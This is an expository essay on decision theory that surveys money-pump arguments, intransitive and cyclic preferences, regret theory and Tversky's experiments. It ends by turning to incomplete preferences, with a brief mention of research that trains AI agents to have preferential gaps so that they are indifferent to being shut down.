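A third pump avoids the problem of trust without these restrictions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reverse the order of the offers and let each acceptance end the dealings. In the version with the dean's contracts, the candidate starts with A.

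1. The dean offers to take $20 and let her keep A, which leaves her with A-minus.
2. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, without a fee.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her C for A, also without a fee.

At the last offer, she would take C, since she prefers it to A. If she refused B, she would therefore end up with C, so she would take B, which she prefers to C. If she refused to pay at the start, she would then end up with B, and she prefers A-minus to B. So she pays $20 to keep contract A, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

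A proof by contradiction needs only the modest assumption that an agent who has made no irrational move stays rational and expects to stay rational as long as it makes none. The argument therefore avoids the problem of trust, even though she reaches the offer of B only by refusing to pay and backward induction implies that she should not refuse.

Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. The candidate then reaches the offer of B still rational and still trusting her own rationality. Suppose that refusing B is rational too. She would then reach the offer of C without having made a mistake, and she would take it. She can predict this when she is offered B, so she knows that refusing B will get her C, which she likes less than B. Refusing B is therefore irrational, and she would take B. But then refusing to pay gets her B, which she likes less than A-minus. So refusing to pay isn't rational,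 which contradicts the first supposition.

The same method fails when the dean repeats his offers. If refusing his first offer is rational, one can show that the candidate would end up with B. To reach a contradiction, one would also have to show that accepting leads to something she prefers to B. But if refusing is rational, accepting may be irrational, and after an irrational move she might do anything. If she expects that accepting would leave her with C, refusing is the right choice and there is no contradiction.

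The loss can be large. If each preference in the cycle holds even when the preferred option costs one cent more, an exploiter can make a long series of offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The last choice is between A for free and C for one cent. The offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to an opening offer to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, the agent accepts the opening offer. The method also works for cycles of more than three options.

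One could object that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying the $20. She can't make her later self turn down C, so she can't keep A for free, and A-minus is the best she can get. Gustafsson accepts that her choice is reasonable given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, since only her preferences for B over C and for C over A prevent her from keeping A. If she ranked A above both, she would refuse every offer and keep A.

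### Refusing to deal

Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming can reject the offers. This is a good answer to the original pump, which ends as soon as the agent refuses, but not to the version in which the candidate can pay at the start. To keep A for free, she would have to refuse three times, the last time turning down a contract she prefers.

She might say instead that she never pays for a swap, whatever she prefers. But then any fee, however small, outweighs the difference between the contracts for her. Gustafsson takes rationality to require that an agent be willing to pay at least a small amount to get what she strictly prefers.

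Arif Ahmed suggested a subtler form of refusal in 2017. A self-regulating agent, as he defines it, avoids where it can any move that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list. The candidate would not have picked A-minus from a list that also contained A, so she refuses to pay anything and goes on to take B. Gustafsson objects that she knows the real choice is between A-minus and B, and that she prefers A-minus.

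He also describes a pump that self-regulation does not stop. Suppose a draw will give the candidate one of the three contracts, with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave her alone if she pays one fee. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to exchange her contract for the one she prefers to it, at twice the fee. She would accept whichever contract she drew, so if she refuses to pay now, she still has equal chances of getting A, B and C, but she loses two fees. If she pays now, she has the same chances and loses only one. She would have picked the draw without any fee from a full list of results, but she can't reach it. She would have rejected both of the results she can reach, so the rule forbids neither, and she pays the single fee. This version needs an additional premise, that an agent prefers the cheaper of two lotteries that give it equal chances of the same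 contracts.

### Sticking to a plan

McClennen denies that a rational agent has to take its later choices as given. His resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would by then prefer to do something else. A resolute candidate could plan to turn down all the dean's offers, follow the plan, and keep A for free.

Gustafsson considers several accounts of what happens when the candidate is offered C, and argues that none of them successfully defends cyclic preferences. On the most literal account, she still prefers C but chooses A. If the descriptions of A and C include everything she cares about, this looks irrational. David Gauthier defended such choices by arguing that carrying out the plan is better for the agent than never having adopted it. The candidate does prefer A to A-minus, which she would have ended up with without a plan. But when the dean offers her C, the alternative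 to A is C, which she prefers.

On another account, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now ranks A above C. She then escapes the pump by giving up the cycle, which is the conclusion the money-pump argument supports. A third possibility is that the plan makes her unable to accept, as the ropes on the mast prevented Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. But tying oneself to a mast is an additional option, which belongs on the decision tree from the start if the candidate has it, and we can imagine a version where it costs more than $20.

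The most interesting explanation is that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being pumped. She would then be choosing between "A, having kept my plan" and "C, having broken it", and could prefer the first. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. Likewise, once she can no longer get A for free, the fact that she could have had it is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may reasonably want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

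An agent can escape any money pump if it may split its options as freely as Maurice wanted to. Gustafsson blocks this escape by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so that "A-minus, when I could have kept A" is not a separate option. This rule needs the same kind of outside judgement as Broome's principle. The pump argument therefore cannot fully achieve its purpose, which was to give a Humean a practical reason to avoid cycles without appealing to good and bad reasons for preference.

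Gustafsson's case also relies on the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. A follower of McClennen denies this, so the two sides may simply disagree about whether a past decision can be a reason to act. Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he thinks rationality applies to each action rather than to whole courses of action, and he argues that it therefore does not require resoluteness.

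Resoluteness is also of limited use to an agent with cyclic preferences, because the agent must first choose a plan. The candidate could plan to keep A, to get B, or to get C, but whichever she considers, she prefers one of the others. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if an agent can still judge some of its members worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if it cannot. The candidate can pick a contract and stick to it if her cycle is benign, but if it is vicious, she has no acceptable plan to follow.

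### From losing money to being irrational

Even if a pump works, it may not show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubts that this makes their preferences irrational. If cyclic preferences are irrational, he writes, "this has to be shown by other means." When he and Gustafsson published their improved pump twenty years later, they left the matter open.

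Gustafsson takes a firmer position in his later book. He thinks the argument only requires that the situation be possible, because an agent's rationality should not depend on whether it happens to meet a clever dean. This also answers the objection that money pumps are rare, or that people notice what is happening and stop. Someone who revises her preferences after a few bad trades has accepted the conclusion the argument was meant to establish.

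Brian Hedden compared the candidate to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Neither player is irrational, although together they bring about a result that both dislike, and perhaps the same is true of the candidate at noon and the candidate at one o'clock. But the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every stage and knows what she has chosen so far. It would be strange if an agent whose preferences stayed the same could not coordinate with itself.

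A more serious worry is that pump arguments prove too much. Consider an agent that only prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers it an endless series of payments, each in exchange for agreeing to continue. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a fee. Each further payment looks worth taking, but an agent that takes them all loses money, even though its preferences are faultless.

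Gustafsson answers that backward induction cannot require the agent to take them all. If it did, the agent would foresee at the start that going on leads to a loss, and it would refuse the first payment. But wherever the agent stops, it gives up a further payment it could have had. In infinite cases, then, an agent with perfectly good preferences can be forced to pass up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality and sets aside a pump that Rabinowicz published in 2001, in which an agent with cyclic preferences merely turns down free money. It isn't obvious that paying money and missing out on it should be treated differently, since an agent that cares only about its final balance ends up $20 below what it could have had in either case if the amount is $20.

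### States and histories

The dean's story assumes that contract A at the end is the same as contract A at the beginning, apart from the money. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that money-pump arguments are unclear about what the options are and what it means to prefer one of them.

Suppose an agent's preferences concern momentary states of the world, and each state includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent moves from A to C to B and back to A, it has lost nothing, because it is in A again and, by assumption, does not care how it got there or how many times it has completed the cycle.

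If the agent also cares about money, its balance must be part of the state. Suppose the agent pays $1 for each move. It starts in A with $10 and returns to A three moves later with $7, which is a different and worse state. This harms the agent only because it can't create $3 to restore the first state, and a planning agent can take that into account.

An agent that plans may move to a state it likes less than its current one in order to reach a state it likes more. If it likes C best, then A, then B, and can get from A to C only through B, it will move from A to B. Its preference between two states therefore doesn't determine whether it will move from one to the other. Reinforcement learning similarly distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterward. Nostalgebraist concludes that the money pump works only on agents that can't plan,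 and that such agents would do badly even if their preferences formed an ordering.

The last point is right about the original pump but not about the version with payment at the start, where the candidate plans as far ahead as anyone could and pays because of that planning. But the question of what her preferences are about remains open, and much of the discussion under the post was about it.

The main reply is that preferences should range over whole histories. An agent that has to go through B to reach C is then choosing between the history "stay in A" and the history "be in B for a while, then in C". It prefers the latter, so it never acts against its preferences. An agent that happily pays to go round the cycle endlessly likes that history. It may have a perfectly good ordering that ranks this history first, and nobody is exploiting it.

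Nostalgebraist responds that this makes the theory almost empty. Nobody chooses between two complete accounts of the rest of their life, and people could compare such accounts only by adding up their preferences about the events within them. An agent's ranking of histories could be transitive even if its tastes were wildly different at every moment. If preferences range over histories alone, the arguments about sequences of trades also have nothing to apply to, since they assume preferences that an agent applies again and again.

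Histories do make transitivity easier to satisfy, just as labelling options with their menus did. The reply is that we rarely need to distinguish every history from every other. The commenter who defended histories gives the example of a person who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. She keeps paying and returning to the same shirt, but this isn't a money pump, because she gets what she wants each day.

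Now suppose she holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and for that day she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She exchanges the red ticket for a yellow one, the yellow one for a green one, and finally the green one and $1 for a red one. On Monday she will wear red, as she would have anyway, and be $1 poorer. Each ticket determines which shirt she wears on a given date, which is part of a history, so the pump doesn't depend on treating the options as momentary states.

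The example also requires that the trades themselves not affect how she ranks the results. If she cared only about Monday's shirt and her money, she would see no difference between "red after three exchanges" and "red after none" except the $1. But if she enjoyed exchanging tickets, the enjoyment would be another difference, and she might consider it worth $1.

A planner could still escape by stopping at the yellow ticket, but the pump also works on these tickets with payment at the start. Someone offers to let her keep the red ticket for $1. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for a green ticket, and if she refuses that, for a yellow one. At the end she would take yellow over red, so before that she would take green over yellow, and at the start she pays $1 to keep red rather than end up with green. This version answers nostalgebraist's point about planning and treats the options as parts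 of histories. It does require that the agent not care about the bargaining for its own sake, which is a real restriction, though a mild one for most people choosing shirts or contracts.

### Intransitivity without a cycle

Even if a money pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, it does not show that rational preferences must form an ordering, because preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who likes sweet coffee and can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three lumps to one.

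If she starts with three lumps, she can safely refuse to pay to keep them. She will refuse to swap them for one lump but may swap them for two, which she likes just as much. She ends up with two or three lumps and has lost no money.

One way to extend the argument is to break the ties with small fees. If the drinker is indifferent between two lumps and three, she should prefer two lumps to three lumps with a one-penny fee. Enough such fees turn her preferences into a cycle. But this step assumes part of transitivity, and many counterexamples to transitivity would also be counterexamples to this assumption. A person who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still be indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1, although she would prefer to get it for free. Gustafsson replies that if small fees don't break an agent's indifference, she can be exploited by the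 same kind of money pump as an agent with a preferential gap.

In 2010 he proposed another method, which uses gambles instead of fees. Suppose a wheel will stop on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker can choose between three gambles.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

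If the wheel stops on red, gamble 1 gives her something she prefers to the result of gamble 2. If it stops on blue or green, the two results are equally good. Under a dominance principle, she should prefer a gamble that is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event with a positive chance of happening. So she should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. In the same way, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, because its result is better on green, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because its result is better on blue. These preferences form a cycle, so someone can pump money from her by trading gambles instead of cups of coffee.

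Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but doubts that it always applies. Whether it applies depends on what the agent believes, and the wheel's designer can't dictate that. If the drinker is certain that the wheel will never stop on red, she has no reason to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, so the cycle disappears and the pump for cycles no longer works on her. She still doesn't have an ordering, because she prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1 but should then be indifferent between gambles 1 and 2.

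Mongin's deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber comparing climbs to Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres), who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is very fit, all three will bore him equally, and if he is unfit, all three will be equally dreadful. He will have a preference only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will notice only large differences. He will be indifferent between Mont Blanc and Monte Rosa, and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, but will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso.

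When gambles depend on his fitness, the climber has only one strict preference, in one of the three events. Mongin shows that a cycle of gambles needs at least three strict preferences, so bets on his fitness cannot produce a cycle. Bets on a coloured wheel do not obviously produce one either. Each colour could turn up with any of the three levels of fitness, so the climber has no fixed ranking of the mountains given that the wheel stops on, say, red. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but limited in scope.

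The coffee drinker is within that scope, provided she thinks every colour possible and her taste for sugar doesn't depend on the wheel. The climber may be too. If he learned that he would be moderately fit, the wheel would be the only remaining uncertainty, and he would have the same cyclic preferences over gambles as the coffee drinker. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which an agent's preferences lead to exploitation, so the one in which the climber knows his fitness might be enough. Someone who shares Rabinowicz's doubts will reply that a loss in some other possible situation does little to show whether the climber is reasonable to be indifferent between mountains whose heights he can barely tell apart.

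## Cases in which intransitive preferences are said to be reasonable

The coffee drinker and the climber are indifferent between options they can barely tell apart, so their preferences are intransitive but not cyclic. If each unnoticeable step also brought a small benefit, they would strictly prefer taking each step, and their preferences could become cyclic.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. As White (2017) explains the case, the man can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers the higher one because of the money. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off.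 He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Each of these preferences looks reasonable on its own. The usual reply is that the steps can't all be painless. If 1 felt exactly like 0, 2 exactly like 1, and so on, then 1,000 would feel exactly like 0. So some neighbouring settings must feel different, even if he doesn't notice when he compares them directly. He can detect some of these differences indirectly. For example, if he can tell 40 from 0 but can't tell 39 from 0, then 39 and 40 must feel different.

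Comparing the pain with the money suggests the same thing. If avoiding the pain of all 1,000 steps is worth at least $10 million to him, avoiding the pain of each step is worth at least $10,000 on average, so for at least one step, avoiding the pain is worth at least as much as the $10,000 he gets for it. A defender of his preferences will deny that the harms of the steps add up like this. On that view, pain he can't notice when he turns the dial gives him no reason to refuse $10,000, although the accumulated pain gives him a strong reason to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. The two sides disagree about whether a change too small to notice can matter to him.

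### Spectrum arguments

In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used series of small changes to argue that "worse than" is itself intransitive. One of Temkin's arguments compares pains of different intensity and duration in lives that may be extremely long. Its four premises cannot all be true.

1. Any pain is less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long.
2. A finite series of such slight reductions leads from torture to mild discomfort.
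3. Two years of torture are worse than mild discomfort of any length.
4. If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

The first two premises imply that each pain in the series is worse than the one before. The fourth then implies that the mild discomfort at the end is worse than the torture at the beginning, which contradicts the third. Temkin rejects the fourth premise. He suggests that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration determines which pain is worse when the two are similar in intensity, but intensity does when one is agony and the other a nuisance.

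Some critics reject the third premise instead. They think that a long enough period of mild discomfort would be worse than two years of torture, and that we resist this conclusion because we can't imagine such long periods. Others reject the first premise, which could fail if, for example, the badness of a pain lasting *t* years were its intensity multiplied by *t*/(*t* + 1). At any given intensity, longer pains would always be worse, but badness could never exceed intensity, so a pain of intensity 1 could never be as bad as two years at intensity 100.

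| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 99 | 4 | 79.2 |
| 98 | 8 | 87.1 |
| 97 | 16 | 91.3 |
| 96 | 32 | 93.1 |
| 95 | 64 | 93.5 |
| 94 | 128 | 93.3 |

The formula gives an ordering, and the first premise fails at the last step in the table. A slightly milder pain, such as one of intensity 94.5, would still be worse than 64 years at 95 if it lasted twice as long. But these reductions have to keep shrinking, and a series that starts with two years at 100 can never get below an intensity of 66.7 this way. The intuition behind the first premise may support only the weaker claim that, for any pain, some slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted twice as long. That claim is compatible with transitivity. Temkin's supporters can fairly reply that the formula doesn't explain why doubling the duration should outweigh a one-point reduction at 96 but not at 95.

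### Deciding by a majority of criteria

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can produce a cycle even if every voter has a preference ordering. A person who chooses whichever option is better on most criteria can produce a cycle in the same way. May (1954) tested this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

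| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Seventeen of the students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function represents people's preferences even approximately. This is a strong conclusion, given that most of the students' preferences were transitive.

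One objection to choosing by majority is that it ignores the size of the differences. Each winner in May's example is one place ahead on two criteria and two places behind on the third. Scoring each partner on every criterion and adding up the scores would have given the students an ordering. But adding requires a common scale for looks and money, which someone who can only rank the partners on each criterion doesn't have.

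Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting also applies to a person who ranks options by several criteria. Suppose there are at least three options, the criteria may rank them in any way, and an option that is better than another on every criterion must be ranked above it. Then a rule that always produces an ordering must either let one criterion settle every strict comparison, or let the comparison of X and Y depend on how the criteria rank a third option, Z. A person can avoid both by having cyclic preferences, but also by leaving some pairs unranked.

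The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from George Schumm with the same structure as the coffee drinker's three gambles. A buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the balls of the other two colours as attractive in one box as in the other. The cycle again depends on intransitive indifference, this time among the balls of each colour.

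### Regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. In this theory, a person choosing between two actions compares what the actions would yield in each possible state of the world. The person feels regret if the chosen action yields less than the other would have, and large shortfalls count disproportionately. Suppose three states are equally likely and three actions have the following payoffs.

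| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

B pays 10 more than A in each of the first two states, but 20 less in the third. If a shortfall of 20 outweighs two gains of 10, the person prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C, which pays 20 less than B in state 2, and C to A, which pays 20 less than C in state 1.

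If each difference counted by its square, for example, the comparison between A and B would give 400 in favour of A and 100 + 100 in favour of B. If differences counted in proportion to their size, the two sides would balance and she would be indifferent. Someone who picked the action that does better in most states would have the opposite cycle, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C.

Each action offers an equal chance of 10, 20 or 30, so a critic can say that there is no reason to prefer one to another. The theory's defenders answer that people care about what they could have had, and that an action's consequences include the regret it may cause. But if so, "10 when I could have had 30" is a different outcome from "10 when I could have had 20". A may then count as a different option when the alternative is B than when it is C, and the cycle disappears in the same way as Maurice's did.

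Several experiments suggest that people have cycles of this kind. Many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, pointed out that this could reflect a cycle between the two gambles and a sure amount of money. It could also mean that people answer questions about prices differently from questions about choices. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, also discuss the possibility that the experimenters' methods of eliciting prices produced the effect.

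An experiment that asks only for choices avoids the problem with prices. The three economists ran one with three states, which had probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. One option paid 18 in the first state and nothing otherwise, another paid 8 in the first two states and nothing in the third, and the last paid 4 for certain. In regret theory, the gap between 18 and 4 in the first state counts for more than the gaps between 18 and 8 and between 8 and 4 combined. In the second state, the gap between 8 and nothing counts for more than two gaps of 4. Both effects make the first option look better when people compare it directly with the third than when they compare each of them with the second. The theory therefore allows people to prefer the first option to the third, the third to the second and the second to the first, but it doesn't allow the opposite cycle, so it predicts that cycles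 in the first direction will be more common.

In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden ran four further experiments and found the predicted imbalance again. They also ruled out the explanation that people give a payoff more weight when it is spread over several states. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* controlled for the same effect and still found a disproportionate aversion to large regrets, which supports the theory's main assumption more directly.

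### Ignoring small differences

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes a simpler source of cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, he chooses the one with the higher IQ, and otherwise he chooses the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and the lower their IQ, the more experience they have. He then prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

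Tversky's main experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The cards gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so similar chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar chances, and the better chance when the chances differed widely. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and kept eight. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

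One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses x over y and y over z each at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, and five of the violations were statistically significant by his test.

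Tversky found similar results in a second experiment, in which 15 students, selected from 36, chose between college applicants. About 31 per cent of the triples of applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When Tversky showed one student the cycles in his choices, the student said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

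Tversky also proved a theorem about people who compare options one attribute at a time. They decide how much the difference between the options on each attribute counts, then add up the results. If there are at least three attributes, their preferences are transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. A threshold below which differences count for nothing violates this condition. So does giving extra weight to large differences, as regret theory does with states in place of attributes.

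Tversky doubted that intransitive preferences are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually gives a good approximation to what people want, and most situations aren't designed to exploit it. But it can also lead to bad choices. He describes a buyer who starts with a car for $2,089, agrees to one accessory after another because each seems cheap relative to the total, and ends up with a $2,593 car that he likes less than the original. This seems better explained as a useful shortcut gone wrong, since the buyer himself would reject the result.

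### Cycles or changing orderings

Tversky's experiment may not show cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two proposed places is nearer to her classroom. On Mondays the order of the places by distance is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive on each day.

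Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Suppose someone chooses x over y on 90 per cent of occasions and y over z on 90 per cent. If every choice reflects an ordering, they must hold both preferences, and so prefer x to z, at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, the probability of choosing x over z must be at least the sum of the other two probabilities minus 1. The academic passes this test, since she chooses A over C one third of the time and the minimum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A colleague who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent, would fail it, although he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

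On this test, six of Tversky's eight students had choice frequencies that broke at least one of these limits. Only one student broke them by more than chance could readily explain, though another was on the borderline. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed likely to produce cycles, so this is weak evidence of intransitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. The students chose between gambles from three sets, facing each pair 20 times. One set was Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, another had gambles with equal expected winnings, and the third had gambles for goods such as coffees and paperbacks. Of the 54 sets of results, 23 satisfied the limits exactly and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly.

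Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of attribute-by-attribute comparison predicted. But the academic also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so these violations can't show whether the individuals' preferences were cyclic at any one time.

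*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum 2011) focuses on the assumption that people draw an ordering at random for each choice. Choice frequencies can also hide cycles. Suppose a person's preferences form a cycle in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half. She chooses each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time, so she passes the test without ever having an ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data as well, but prefer their model because it is simpler.

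This limitation matters even more for group data. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets, including some from the regret experiments, and found only four significant violations. But pooled frequencies don't show whether any one person's three choices formed a cycle, which is what the regret experiments counted.

Even if the test is right, it supports only part of the standard theory. The academic never has intransitive preferences, but no single ordering of the three places governs her choices from week to week. An ordering that did would have to rank something more stable, such as distances.

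### Choosing from a menu with a cycle

A person whose preferences form a cycle may still have to choose among all the options in it. Chrisoula Andreou's *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that the usual theory forbids the self-torturer to stop at any setting from 0 to 999, because he prefers the next setting and could still stop there instead. Setting 1,000 is no better a choice at the outset, because he would rather stay at 0. Quinn concluded that the self-torturer should make a reasonable plan to stop at some setting and keep to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he gets there.

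He still needs a way to choose the plan. One proposal is the top-cycle rule, which selects the smallest group of options whose members are all preferred to everything outside the group. If Bob could also have a Telemann record that he likes less than the other three, the rule would exclude Telemann and let him take Mozart, Haydn or Beethoven. The rule doesn't help the self-torturer, because all 1,001 settings belong to one cycle and he would be allowed to choose any of them, even 1,000.

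The stricter rule that Gustafsson considered for the dean's candidate does better. It excludes an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Suppose the self-torturer prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 100 apart, and the lower one otherwise. Setting 0 then beats 201 and everything that 201 beats, so the rule excludes 201. It excludes every higher setting for the same reason, but allows settings 0 to 200.

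Andreou's own solution relies on non-comparative judgements. The man may find some settings terrible and others acceptable, and these judgements can give him a reason to avoid a terrible setting when an acceptable one is available, even though his preferences between settings form a cycle. Duncan MacIntosh instead argues in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) that neither having intransitive preferences nor acting on them is irrational, so the man needn't stop at all. That is hard to accept if the man would give up everything he had gained to return to the start.

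If the man chooses a setting sensibly, one could say that he has an ordering after all, with that setting at the top. Donald Davidson would have favoured this kind of interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and argued that nobody would understand a measure of length that wasn't transitive. On this view, the man's willingness to take each further step doesn't fully show his preferences.

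His choices from smaller menus can help to decide the matter. Suppose he picks 100 from the full range. If he would also stay at 100 when offered a single move to 101, he has given up at least one preference in the cycle. If he would take the single move, he violates alpha, because he chooses 100 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, and no ordering of the settings fits both choices.

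Sergio Tenenbaum thinks the man should choose in this way. *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), The Varsity student newspaper's report of a talk he gave, says that under his solution the man may stop at some point in a series of choices but should always advance when he has only one choice to make. An ordering could fit this advice only if reaching 101 in a single choice were a different option from reaching 101 in a series. But the man cares only about the pain and the money, which are the same in both cases.

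## Options that cannot be ranked, and agents designed to have them

The self-torturer can compare any two settings of his dial, but his preferences form a cycle. Other people have no cycles in their preferences but still violate the standard theory, because they cannot rank some pairs of options. The theory's completeness requirement rules out such gaps, but the arguments for it are weaker than the arguments against cycles. Whether preferences must be complete is now also a practical question, because one group of researchers trains artificial agents to have gaps so that the agents have no preference about when people shut them down.

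### The small-improvement test

The free drink that might not have tipped Bob towards the concert was an example of the small-improvement test. Clara could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and after much thought she prefers neither career to the other. She thinks an extra dollar a year would make the legal career slightly better, so if she had been indifferent, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinet. But she still prefers neither, so she has a preferential gap.

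A big enough raise might settle a choice between two careers that cannot be ranked. Suppose Clara scores careers for money and for music but has no exact exchange rate between them. She gives money between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and music the rest, and she prefers one career to another only if it wins at every weight in that range. Law scores 9 for money and 2 for music, and the clarinet scores 3 and 8. The clarinet wins by 6.0 to 4.8 when money gets 40 per cent, and law wins by 6.2 to 5.0 when money gets 60 per cent, so she prefers neither. Raising law's money score to 9.1 changes neither result, but raising it to 13 makes law win throughout the range.

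The test assumes that Clara's preferences are otherwise transitive. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single lump of sugar would also fail it, although she calls herself indifferent. Someone who has a definite ranking but doesn't yet know it would fail too, since a dollar won't sway a person who suspects that one career is far better for her but can't tell which.

Samuelson's definition of preference by choice seemed to hide gaps in an agent's preferences, because an agent that must choose always chooses something. Repeated choices can reveal them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) uses a behavioural definition, on which an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. If it still chooses at random after one option improves slightly, it has a gap. An observer who overlooks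 gaps can misread the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if a person has to choose between options she can't compare, and picks one today and the other tomorrow, she looks irrational to a machine that learns from her choices.

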